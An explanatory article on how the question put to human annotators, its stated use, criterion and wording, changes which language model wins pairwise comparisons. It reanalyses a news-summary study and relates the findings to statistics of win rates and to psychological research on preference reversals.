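# How the question put to human annotators changes which language model they prefer

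## How people are used to compare language models

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. A computer can check some replies, for example by verifying a sum or running code against tests. A summary, a letter or a piece of advice has no single correct answer to check against, so the people who build or buy models ask other people, called annotators, which reply is better. Annotators may be paid or volunteers. Their standard task is the pairwise comparison, in which an annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one.

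Many decisions depend on these choices. A company that needs a summariser for its own documents can compare a few candidates on a small sample before it commits. Individuals make similar comparisons. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers and found that 82% had informally tested models on their own prompts, often by reading outputs side by side. Public leaderboards rank models using large numbers of votes. Developers also use preference judgements as training data. They fit a reward model, which learns from annotators' choices to score new outputs, and then train a chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. The question put to annotators therefore affects how the finished chatbot writes.

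The question matters because "better" can mean different things. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024), annotators judging news summaries preferred one model in general and another when asked which summary best captured the main details.

### From one judgement to a win rate

Suppose an evaluator, whoever runs the comparison, wants to know whether model A or model B writes better summaries. The evaluator gives both models the same article and the same prompt. An annotator then reads the two summaries, without the models' names, and an instruction, which is the question and guidance given to the annotator rather than to the models. The annotator chooses a summary, the evaluator records the choice, and they repeat the procedure with the next article. If A's summary wins on 55 out of 100 articles, A has a win rate of 55% against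 B.

Small details of this procedure can change the result. What people read first influences their judgment, so *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) advises evaluators to shuffle which model appears in which position. The annotator guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) warn against assuming that a letter stands for a fixed model, because the labels A and B change at random from row to row. Even when the names are hidden, a model's style can reveal which model it is. In *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations, often spending more than an hour on each comparison. They could still recognise some models, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

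A model's win rate depends on how ties are counted. In GDPval, experts graded 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as a human professional's. Counting each tie as half a win would lower that figure. How often annotators declare a tie also depends heavily on what they are judging. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of outputs on five separate questions. Ties made up 13.8% of the answers about overall quality and 94.6% of the answers about safety. Excluding ties would leave about 1,900 judgements for calculating a win rate on overall quality and about 120 for one on safety.

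### From win rates to a ranking

With two models, the win rate settles the order. With fifty models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and some of those pairs will hardly ever meet. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that it also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model gets a single score s, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one model beats the other:

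P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives about 55%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. To fit the statistical model, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the evaluator can set one language model's score to any value and measure the others from there. The scores also allow a comparison between language models that were never paired directly, if a chain of comparisons links them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists that condition among the statistical model's assumptions, along with unbiased sampling of the comparisons.

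The formula has no term for the question annotators were asked. For example, half the votes might come from people who want brevity and half from people who want detail, with model A winning 70% of the first half and 30% of the second. The two models would then get equal fitted scores, even though each group prefers a different one. If three quarters of the votes came from people who want brevity, A's win rate would rise to 60% and it would take the lead, although the outputs and each group's preferences would be the same.

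On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type any prompt they like and vote between two anonymous models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose pairwise votes because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many people. Each voter therefore applies their own idea of "better", and the score averages over all of them. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for data analysis, adds terms to the scoring formula for the position of an output and for features of the analyses. A term for the question annotators were asked could be added in the same way, but only if the evaluator recorded which question each judgement answered.

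### What an evaluator can change

An evaluator can hold the two outputs fixed and still vary five parts of the set-up.

- The stated use is the purpose an instruction tells the annotator to imagine. Shaib and colleagues asked for one ranking on the assumption that the reader was monitoring the news for important world events.
- The criterion is the single quality the instruction asks about. The guidelines in *PADMÉ* (2026) open with "Judge one criterion, and nothing else", and add that a conversation can fail its task and still win on the criterion.
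- User context consists of facts about the person asking, or what that person wants. Itzhak and colleagues used an automated judge, a language model that does the comparing in place of a person. On the same coding prompts it gave GPT-5.1 a win rate of 3% against a smaller model when judging for a beginner, and 91% when judging for an advanced user.
- The answer format may be a choice between two outputs, a ranking of several, or a score for each. After a pilot study, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) settled on a yes-or-no question about whether a reply was reasonable, on the ground that forcing a choice between two reasonable replies adds noise.
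- What the annotator sees covers everything else on the screen. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, annotators read raw Markdown, where a heading shows up as a number sign and bold type as asterisks.

Published evaluations often differ in several of these respects at once, which makes it hard to say why their results differ. Readers often cannot find out what question the annotators were asked. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey of 478 quality questions from research on generated text. The researchers had not reported the exact wording for 311 of them, and had not named the criterion for 98. Studies that name the same criterion may also have measured different things, since the survey found that "fluency" covered 15 different criteria.

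### One item or the whole ranking

Changing the question can reverse annotators' preference on individual items without reversing the ranking of the models. Mikhailov and colleagues found 225 pairs, 10.2% of their total, in which annotators preferred one output on one specific criterion and the other output on another. The effect on the ranking depends on the direction of these flips. Suppose model A beats model B on 60 of 100 items under the first question, and the preference flips on 20 items under the second. If ten flips favour A and ten favour B, A still wins 60 and the ranking stands. If all 20 favour B, A drops to 40 and the ranking reverses. If A starts at 52, a net loss of three items is enough to reverse it. A reversal between two evenly matched models is therefore weak evidence that the question made much difference.

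### Different purposes and different wordings

A person may prefer a two-sentence summary when they want to know within ten seconds whether anything happened overnight, but a longer one when they are preparing a briefing. This is purpose-dependence, in which the preference changes because the question concerns a different use or criterion, and the change can be reasonable. GDPval contains a likely example. In their comments, the experts credited Claude Opus 4.1 with better formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 with more careful instruction-following and calculation. Claude came first overall, but a client who plans to redo the slides could sensibly prefer GPT-5.

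A framing effect is a change in preference caused by how a question is worded or presented, when its meaning stays the same. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this version, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the certain option meant that 400 people would die, and only 22% chose it.

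Such answers violate what Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), call the principle of invariance: different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. Two descriptions concern the same choice if the person deciding would, on reflection, regard them as equivalent. This test also works for annotation. Annotators would plainly regard "Which summary is better?" and "Which summary is worse?" as describing the same choice, so they contradict themselves if they pick the same summary both times. They would not regard "Which is better?" and "Which captures the main details?" as equivalent, so they can answer those differently without being inconsistent. Whether "helpful" and "useful" are equivalent is less clear, but an evaluator could ask the annotators.

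Expertise does little to protect people from framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman describe a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, in which the share favouring radiation rose from 18% to 44% when the statistics gave deaths instead of survivors. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. In text evaluation, the framing can be subtle. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example "How much more fluent is sentence A vs. sentence B?", which implies that A is more fluent.

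### Sampling error

Some apparent reversals are due to chance. A hundred articles are a sample of those the models might have to summarise, and another hundred would produce a slightly different win rate. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1−p)/n) for a win rate p over n independent judgements. With p near 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is about five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so if model A has a win rate of 55%, the interval runs from about 45% to 65%, and A may well be the weaker model. Uncertainty of this size is common, since Gehrmann and colleagues cite a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. Halving the standard error requires four times as many judgements.

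The relevant error for a reversal is the standard error of the difference between the two win rates. If a model wins 55% of the time under one question and 45% under another, each on a separate set of 100 articles, the standard error of the difference is about seven points. Chance alone would produce a difference of ten points or more roughly one time in six. Asking both questions about the same articles usually gives a more precise estimate, because each article's peculiarities affect both results. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing two models on the same test.

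The standard error formula can understate uncertainty in two ways. First, it ignores grouping among judgements. When three annotators judge the same hundred pairs, the 300 judgements still cover only a hundred pairs. In tests where several questions share one passage, Miller found that standard errors that accounted for the grouping could be three times as large as those that did not. Second, the formula ignores variation from the wording of the question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied automated judges and included the variation that comes from the phrasing of the question and the choice of judge. In two applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A larger sample does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate for one wording more precise.

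### Agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement is how far different annotators give the same judgement on the same item. The raw figure is the share of matching answers, but two people answering by coin toss would match half the time. Corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha therefore give the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. If chance accounts for 50%, the corrected value is (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.43. The GDPval experts had almost the same raw agreement, 71%.

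Agreement between annotators varies with the subject and the question. In the same set of research reports, it ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Low agreement may also reflect the answer format more than differences in taste. Five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reached an alpha of only 0.47, but in 63% of their disagreements, one annotator chose a tie and the other picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well.

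People also disagree with themselves. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked to rate the same item again a short time later. A win rate can still be meaningful when agreement is low. If six in ten annotators prefer model A's output on every item, two annotators picked at random will often disagree, but A's win rate will settle near 60% as judgements accumulate. A harder problem is that annotators may be answering different questions. If they are told only to choose the better summary, one may consistently prefer shorter summaries and another more complete ones, and their different criteria will look like noise in the agreement statistic.

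## One set of news summaries judged under four questions

When annotators are asked only to pick the better summary, the evaluator cannot tell which of them wanted brevity and which wanted completeness. Shaib and colleagues avoided this by asking four different questions about the same news summaries. They mainly wanted to know how few articles an evaluator needs to pick the better of two summarisers. They varied the question partly to check whether automatic scores could predict people's choices in different settings. Because the effect of the question was a secondary concern, the design has gaps that a study of the question alone would probably have closed.

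### Models, articles and annotators

All three models in the experiment are now obsolete. FlanT5-XXL was an open model from Google, StableLM an early open chatbot from Stability AI, and GPT-4 a leading commercial model from OpenAI. They were far from equal in general use. LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, ranked GPT-4 first in its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), with an Elo rating of 1,227. The seven-billion-parameter version of StableLM had a rating of 871, ahead of only two other rated models. That gap implies that StableLM would win about 11% of votes against GPT-4. Shaib and colleagues do not state which size of StableLM they used, so the ratings are only a rough guide to what an evaluator would have expected.

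The articles came from CNN/Daily Mail, XSum (BBC articles) and Newsroom, three standard collections. Shaib and colleagues asked FlanT5 for a one-paragraph summary and told the other two models simply to summarise the text. The prompts included no word limit or purpose for the summary. All four questions applied to the same summaries, so a change in win rate between questions cannot come from a model adapting its summary to the purpose.

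Seven professional proofreaders, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, served as annotators. Each worked through 100 articles with three summaries apiece. Three of them covered CNN/Daily Mail, three covered Newsroom, and one covered XSum. They earned a flat $325 and reported spending 10 to 13 hours, which comes to between six and eight minutes per article for everything they had to read and answer. These were the four questions:

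1. "Rank the summaries in order of preference."
2. The same request, with the opening "Assuming you are monitoring the news for important world events".
3. "Which summary best captures the main details of the event being reported on?"
4. "Which summary contains the fewest unnecessary details?"

The first question lets annotators decide what "better" means. The second adds a stated use, and the third and fourth each name a criterion. Although the last two questions call for only one summary, the published win rates cover all three pairs of models, so annotators presumably ranked the summaries for those questions too. Ranking three summaries gives a result for every pair and allows no ties.

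### Win rates under each question

The table gives the win rates that Shaib and colleagues plotted for the 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the last row ranks the models by the three win rates above it.

| | General preference | Monitoring world events | Main details | Fewest unnecessary details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM over FlanT5 | 54% (44–63) | 47% (38–57) | 76% (67–83) | 42% (33–52) |
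| StableLM over GPT-4 | 21% (14–30) | 20% (13–29) | 69% (59–77) | 5% (2–11) |
| FlanT5 over GPT-4 | 21% (14–30) | 27% (19–36) | 27% (19–36) | 30% (22–40) |
| Order, best first | GPT-4, StableLM, FlanT5 | GPT-4, FlanT5, StableLM | StableLM, GPT-4, FlanT5 | GPT-4, FlanT5, StableLM |

GPT-4 ranks first under three of the four questions. Under the question about main details, StableLM beats GPT-4 and also beats FlanT5 by a much wider margin than it does in general. GPT-4 beats FlanT5 under all four questions, by similar margins.

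The paper gives StableLM's win rate over GPT-4 on main details as 76% in the text but 69% in the chart. The 76% is most likely a mistake, since it is the charted figure for StableLM over FlanT5 under the same question. StableLM is clearly ahead of GPT-4 with either figure, so the conclusion is the same.

The intervals come from the Wilson formula, which for a win rate p over n articles gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

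With 100 articles and a win rate near 50%, a Wilson interval differs little from the interval given by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. The difference matters more for small samples and for extreme results such as StableLM's 5%, because a Wilson interval cannot extend below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the Wilson formula for small evaluations, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for binary outcomes.

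The calculation uses n = 100, the number of articles, even though three annotators ranked the summaries of each one. Shaib and colleagues do not explain how they combined the three sets of rankings. If they averaged them, the intervals in the table are somewhat too wide. However, the intervals account only for the choice of articles, and not for the possibility that three other annotators might have given different answers.

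### A strong reversal and a weak one

Shaib and colleagues report that preferences reverse the general ranking in two of the three model pairs. One of these reversals deserves much more confidence than the other.

StableLM's win rate against GPT-4 rises from 21% in general to 69% on main details. This 48-point difference is far too large to be sampling error, since its standard error would be about six points even if the two figures came from separate sets of articles. The intervals also lie on opposite sides of 50%, so the data support the conclusion that these annotators preferred GPT-4 in general and StableLM for main details. If the win rates are averages across the three annotators, at least two of them must have changed their rankings, because one annotator can move the average by at most 33 points.

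The evidence for a flip between StableLM and FlanT5 is much weaker. StableLM wins 54% of the time in general and 47% when annotators imagine monitoring the news. Both intervals include 50%, so it is unclear which model is ahead under either question. The seven-point drop is about equal to its standard error. If each question had been asked about a different set of articles, chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in three. Because the articles were the same, the uncertainty about the drop may be smaller, and the stated use may have lowered StableLM's win rate by a few points. That drop would still not establish a ranking reversal, which requires a true win rate above 50% under one question and below 50% under the other.

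The same caution applies to StableLM's 42% against FlanT5 for fewest unnecessary details. That result points towards FlanT5, but its interval just reaches 50%.

The news-monitoring question had little visible effect on the other two pairs either. StableLM's win rate over GPT-4 changed by one point and FlanT5's by six, both within sampling error. Shaib and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the intended use of a summary, but the only use stated in the experiment produced no clear change on CNN/Daily Mail. The large changes came from the questions that named a criterion. These results support the conclusion that asking about coverage changes the winner, but they are much weaker evidence that telling annotators to imagine a particular reader does.

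The largest contrast in the table is between judgements about main details, where StableLM beat GPT-4 69% of the time, and judgements about unnecessary details, where it did so 5% of the time. If the same annotators answered both questions, then in at least 64% of cases they ranked StableLM's summary higher for capturing the main details and lower for including unnecessary ones. These answers are compatible, since a summary that includes more of everything will include more of both. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) reports a similar split between omissions and additions, with an automated judge's preferred model changing for 102 of 135 hospital admissions.

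Changing the question can also change the size of a model's lead without changing the order. GPT-4 beat StableLM on 79% of judgements under the general question and on 95% when the question was about unnecessary details, and the two intervals do not overlap. A company choosing between these models for terse alerts would have picked GPT-4 on either question, but would have underestimated its advantage if it had used only the general one.

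Shaib and colleagues report that preferences also changed between questions in the other two collections, Newsroom and XSum. Under the general question, preferences between the closest pair of models split 58% to 42% on Newsroom and 68% to 32% on XSum. The XSum results come from a single annotator, so they could reflect one person's reading of the four questions.

### Judging main details without the article

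The interface split the work for each article across two pages. On the first, annotators saw the three summaries, marked any problems such as bad formatting or odd symbols, and ranked them by dragging them into order. The article appeared only on the second page, where annotators marked factual errors. Shaib and colleagues describe the same sequence in a footnote.

This means that annotators decided which summary "best captures the main details" before they had read about the event. They could notice when one summary mentioned something the others left out, but they could not check whether that detail was central to the article or whether the model had invented it. The 69% is therefore best understood as the share of judgements in which StableLM's summary *appeared* to cover the main details better than GPT-4's. Annotators with the article in front of them might have agreed, but the experiment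 did not test that.

The answers about factual errors could have helped, because annotators gave them after reading the article. If StableLM's summaries had contained many errors, its lead on main details would look less impressive. But Shaib and colleagues do not report how many errors annotators found for each model. The question was also loosely worded. It described factual errors as phrases that do not appear in the source article, which, taken literally, would include accurate paraphrases.

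Annotators also disagreed about these more concrete questions. Shaib and colleagues compared the three CNN/Daily Mail annotators two at a time using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The values were 0.52, 0.25 and 0.13 for factual errors, and 0.54, 0.05 and −0.08 for text quality. On text quality, then, one pair agreed moderately well and the other two agreed about as often as expected by chance. Shaib and colleagues suggest that annotators differed in how much they tolerated minor faults, and that checking facts may have been mentally demanding. They report no agreement figures for the rankings, so readers cannot tell whether the three annotators agreed on what counts as a main detail or whether the combined win rate hides a split.

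The same annotators apparently answered all four questions, so differences between the columns of the table cannot come from differences between groups of people. But someone who has just ranked three summaries may repeat that ranking for a similar question to save effort, which could explain why the news-monitoring results are so close to the general ones. Alternatively, an annotator who sees four questions in a row may infer that the evaluator expects four different answers, and exaggerate the differences. Shaib and colleagues do not report varying the order of the questions, which would have helped to detect either effect.

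The news-monitoring instruction also did not suit every article. The sample screen in the paper shows a piece about Clever Hippo, a tool for searching through Facebook apps. Nobody monitoring important world events would want that story. An annotator might reasonably favour the shortest summary because it wastes the least time, or might ignore the stated use and rank the summaries as before. Including such articles in the average would obscure any effect the instruction had on articles about wars or elections.

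### Length as a likely explanation

The Clever Hippo example also suggests why StableLM might have done so well on main details. The three summaries on the screen differ greatly in length. One has about 60 words and covers the tool's search filters. Another has about 115 words and covers the same filters plus the layout of the results, a sorting menu and a list of popular searches. The third is a single 14-word sentence that mentions only that the tool is new and useful. The screen labels them A, B and C without naming the models.

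An annotator who has not read the article will almost certainly choose the longest summary for main details, since it contains nearly everything in the other two and more. That summary is just as likely to do badly on unnecessary details, because its last sentence repeats that the tool is useful and easy to use, and a busy reader could do without the sorting menu. If StableLM usually wrote the longest summary, its length would explain both its 69% and its 5% against GPT-4.

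This explanation is an inference, because Shaib and colleagues do not report the average length of each model's summaries and one example does not establish a pattern. Some indirect evidence supports it. They note in an appendix that BLEU, an automatic score based on overlapping words, works poorly on longer text "as seen with StableLM", which suggests that StableLM's summaries were long. FlanT5's were probably short. In *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models*, Manuvinakurike, Sahay and colleagues (2023) measured summaries of everyday chat conversations. Four smaller versions of FlanT5 wrote summaries 18 to 24% as long as the conversation, while chat-tuned versions of two other open models wrote summaries roughly a third as long. The lengths may well differ for news articles, but the models' general tendencies probably carry over.

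Length also influences annotators who have no source to consult. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), annotators scored summaries from 12 systems without seeing the articles, and a system's average score correlated with the average length of its summaries at 0.83. Those annotators were giving an overall preference, though, and in the experiment with four questions, overall preference went heavily to GPT-4, so length cannot have been the only factor there.

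Length alone does not explain every column of the table either. GPT-4 beat FlanT5 on 70% of the judgements about which summary had the fewest unnecessary details, although FlanT5 should have done best there if its summaries were the shortest. Annotators may have felt that a vague sentence wastes words even when it is short, or their general liking for GPT-4's writing may have influenced their answers. GPT-4's summaries may also have often been the shorter ones. Average word counts would help considerably in deciding between these explanations, and evaluators can easily collect them in a similar comparison.

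Even if length explains the result, the annotators' preference still reversed between the two questions, and by a wide margin. But the result would then show that StableLM included more material, which is useful to someone who dislikes missing things, not that it was better at selecting the important details of a story. An evaluator could test this by asking all three models for summaries of the same length and repeating the main-details question with the article on the screen.

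### Whether fifty articles are enough

Shaib and colleagues conclude that 50 articles are enough to establish which of two models people prefer. They first compared FlanT5 and StableLM using automatic scores on at least 10,000 articles from each collection. The eventual winner was usually clear after 25 to 50 articles, so they collected human judgements on only 100 articles per collection. They then drew 1,000 sets of 25 and 1,000 sets of 50 from those hundred articles, and recorded the lowest, average and highest win rate for each pair of models under the general question. Even the most extreme sets of 50 favoured the same model as the full hundred, but for one pair in each collection, at least one set of 25 favoured the other model.

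This procedure checks whether a small sample agrees with the hundred articles it was drawn from, but not whether those hundred articles gave the right answer. Suppose that FlanT5 would narrowly beat StableLM over all the articles that CNN and the Daily Mail publish, but that this particular hundred happened to favour StableLM. Most of the smaller samples would then favour StableLM too, and would seem to confirm the wrong result.

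A direct calculation gives a better idea of what 50 articles can do. The probability that the weaker model comes out ahead depends on the true win rate of the stronger one:

| True win rate of the better model | Chance that the weaker model leads after 50 articles |
|---|---|
| 54% | about 1 in 4 |
| 58% | about 1 in 10 |
| 60% | about 1 in 17 |
| 70% | about 1 in 1,000 |

These figures assume one yes-or-no result per article and leave out ties of 25 to 25, which would occur about 10% of the time with a true win rate of 54%. Fifty articles are plenty for a comparison like GPT-4 against StableLM in general, where the win rate is 79%, but too few for StableLM against FlanT5. Even if StableLM's true win rate against FlanT5 were 54%, an evaluator who repeated the comparison with 50 new articles would see StableLM ahead only about two times in three.

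The calculation also casts doubt on the paper's own figures. If StableLM beat FlanT5 on 54% of the full hundred, FlanT5 should have won about a quarter of the 1,000 sets of 50. Shaib and colleagues report that it won none. Averaging across three annotators and drawing each set without repeating an article would both reduce the variation between sets. But even if both effects were as large as they could reasonably be, FlanT5 should still have won several per cent of the sets.

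A second discrepancy is in the averages. The average win rate over 1,000 random sets should be within about a point of the win rate for the full hundred. It is for every pair on XSum and Newsroom, but not for two of the three pairs on CNN/Daily Mail. The resampling chart for CNN/Daily Mail may use different data from the chart that compares the four questions, or the plotted values may contain an error. The paper does not mention the mismatch. Both discrepancies concern the general question. They weaken the evidence for the 50-article rule, but neither gives a reason to doubt that StableLM did far better on main details than in general.

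Research on larger sets of human judgements also suggests that close comparisons need more data. Liu and colleagues estimated statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, for pairs of summarisation systems on CNN/Daily Mail. They grouped the pairs by their difference in ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in a human-written reference summary that also appear in the system's summary. For systems one or two points apart, 100 articles gave a power of only about 20%, and 500 articles raised it to about 50%. Samples of 50 to 100 articles reached the usual target of 80% only when the systems were more than five points apart. The annotators checked summaries for individual facts instead of ranking them, so the exact numbers do not transfer to preference judgements. Close comparisons still need more data there, because two models of similar quality will have win rates near 50%, where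 a small sample is least able to show which one is ahead.

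## Why a different question can reverse a preference

Annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to StableLM's when asked for a general preference, but preferred StableLM's when asked about main details, even though the summaries were the same. The simplest explanation is that annotators weigh a summary's various qualities differently depending on the question.

### Qualities and weights

Let a_k(A) be how good output A is on quality k, such as coverage or brevity. Let w_k(q) be the weight annotators give that quality when they answer question q. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

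P(A beats B | question q) = σ(Σ w_k(q)·(a_k(A) − a_k(B))),

where Σ means adding up over all the qualities. Changing the question changes the weights but leaves the differences between the outputs alone. Suppose A leads by one unit on coverage and trails by one unit on brevity. With a weight of 0.7 on coverage and 0.3 on brevity, the sum is 0.4 and A wins about 60% of the time. If the weights swap, A wins about 40% of the time.

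A reversal requires a trade-off like this one. If A is at least as good as B on every quality, none of the differences is negative. Their weighted sum can't be negative either if the weights are non-negative, so A's chance of winning never drops below 50%. If each output is better on at least one quality, some weights will favour A and others will favour B. Those weights may not match any real reader's priorities, though. For example, few people value brevity enough to prefer a six-word summary of an election that leaves out who won.

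The formula assumes that weights are never negative and that, because the terms are added, a strength can always make up for a weakness. Both assumptions can fail. Some readers want more length and others want less, so an evaluator has to split a quality like length into coverage and brevity. Many readers would reject a text with an invented death toll however much it covered, and the formula can represent that only by giving accuracy an enormous weight.

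### The news summaries as a weighted mix

Shaib and colleagues' published win rates allow a rough test. Suppose that the general preference is a mix of the two criteria they asked about, with weight w on main details and 1 − w on fewest unnecessary details. The formula adds up differences before applying σ, so the mix has to use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which undo σ. Log-odds are zero at a win rate of 50% and negative below it.

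For StableLM against GPT-4, the equation is 0.80w − 2.94(1 − w) = −1.32, which gives w = 0.43. The table shows the same calculation for all three pairs.

| | Log-odds, main details | Log-odds, fewest unnecessary details | Log-odds, general preference | Weight on main details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM over GPT-4 | 0.80 | −2.94 | −1.32 | 0.43 |
| StableLM over FlanT5 | 1.15 | −0.32 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
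| FlanT5 over GPT-4 | −0.99 | −0.85 | −1.32 | no mix fits |

The two weights are compatible, given their standard errors of roughly 0.10 and 0.17. Both suggest that annotators asked for a general preference cared somewhat more about avoiding clutter than about coverage. According to the equations, StableLM would rank above FlanT5 if main details got more than about 22% of the weight, but above GPT-4 only if they got more than about 79%. The general order is therefore fairly robust to moderate changes in what annotators care about.

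No weighted average of the two criteria fits the third pair exactly, because FlanT5's general win rate against GPT-4 was lower than its win rate on either criterion. The natural explanation is that annotators also considered other qualities, such as how well the summary reads, but sampling error could also account for the gap. A single weight of 0.4 for all three pairs predicts general win rates of 19%, 57% and 29%, all within the confidence intervals of the observed 21%, 54% and 21%.

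The question about unnecessary details shows a larger mismatch. StableLM won 42% of the time against FlanT5, and FlanT5 won 30% of the time against GPT-4. If each model had one fixed score for concision, StableLM should have won about 24% of the time against GPT-4, but it won 5%. FlanT5's summaries may have varied more from article to article, which would pull its win rates against both rivals towards 50%. The weights therefore only roughly describe the annotators' priorities.

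The calculation assumes that each annotator balances coverage against clutter. But some general judgements may have been based only on coverage and the rest only on clutter. In that case, the general win rate would be a weighted average of the coverage and clutter win rates, and the share of judgements based on coverage would be 25% for the first pair and 35% for the second. The published win rates are consistent with both possibilities.

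### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Psychologists have found that weights shift even between questions that seem equivalent. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for.

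Someone who would rather play the safer of two bets should also ask a higher price to sell it. The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time.

Carelessness alone cannot explain this imbalance. Suppose each student had one true preference for each pair and sometimes misreported it. An even split in the choices would then mean either that true preferences were evenly split or that the students chose more or less at random. If true preferences were evenly split, students should have priced the safer bet higher about half the time, but they did so only 12% of the time. If the choices were random, they should have been unrelated to the prices. But students who chose the safer bet were more than twice as likely as those who chose the riskier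 one to price the safer bet higher.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to make carelessness unlikely. Fourteen students played the bets for money and answered each question three times. Before the last answer, which was binding, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones. The students still put a higher price on the riskier bet in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one, and a higher price on the safer bet in 11% of the cases where they had chosen the riskier one. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own experiments, hoping to explain the effect away, and found that it persisted with real money at stake.

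Another of the 1971 experiments used 49 pairs of bets to find out which features influenced students' choices and prices. The size of the possible loss strongly affected the choices but not the prices. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier one carried the larger loss, and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller loss. The ratio between the two prizes had a correlation of 0.55 with the prices but only −0.03 with the choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who price a bet start from the prize, because it is already in dollars, and then don't adjust enough for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature.

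*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1988) generalised this idea, arguing that the weight people give each quality depends on how they are asked. It compared choice with matching, in which people fill in a missing figure so that two options become equally attractive. One problem concerned two road-safety programmes. The first would reduce annual deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the second would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% preferred the first programme, which saved more lives. Other people saw the same table with one cost missing and had to fill it in. Someone who thinks the programmes would be equally attractive if the first cost $40 million must prefer the second when the first costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured the first programme.

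Their explanation is that people give the more important quality, here lives, more weight when choosing than when matching. People who choose can ask which option is better on that quality, whereas people who match have to work out an exchange rate between the qualities. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the finding to other tasks and found that judgements on a rating scale fell between choice and matching. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) argue instead that people keep the same values but combine them by a different rule when the task changes. The practical consequence for an evaluator is much the same, since the order of preference can change under either explanation.

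### Judging options together or alone

Seeing two options side by side also affects how much weight people give to each attribute. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average salaries the students offered. Those who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the more experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Those who saw only the more experienced candidate offered $26,800, and those who saw only the one with better grades offered $32,700. The $2,000 lead when students saw both candidates could be due to chance, but the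 shift between the two conditions is far too large for that.

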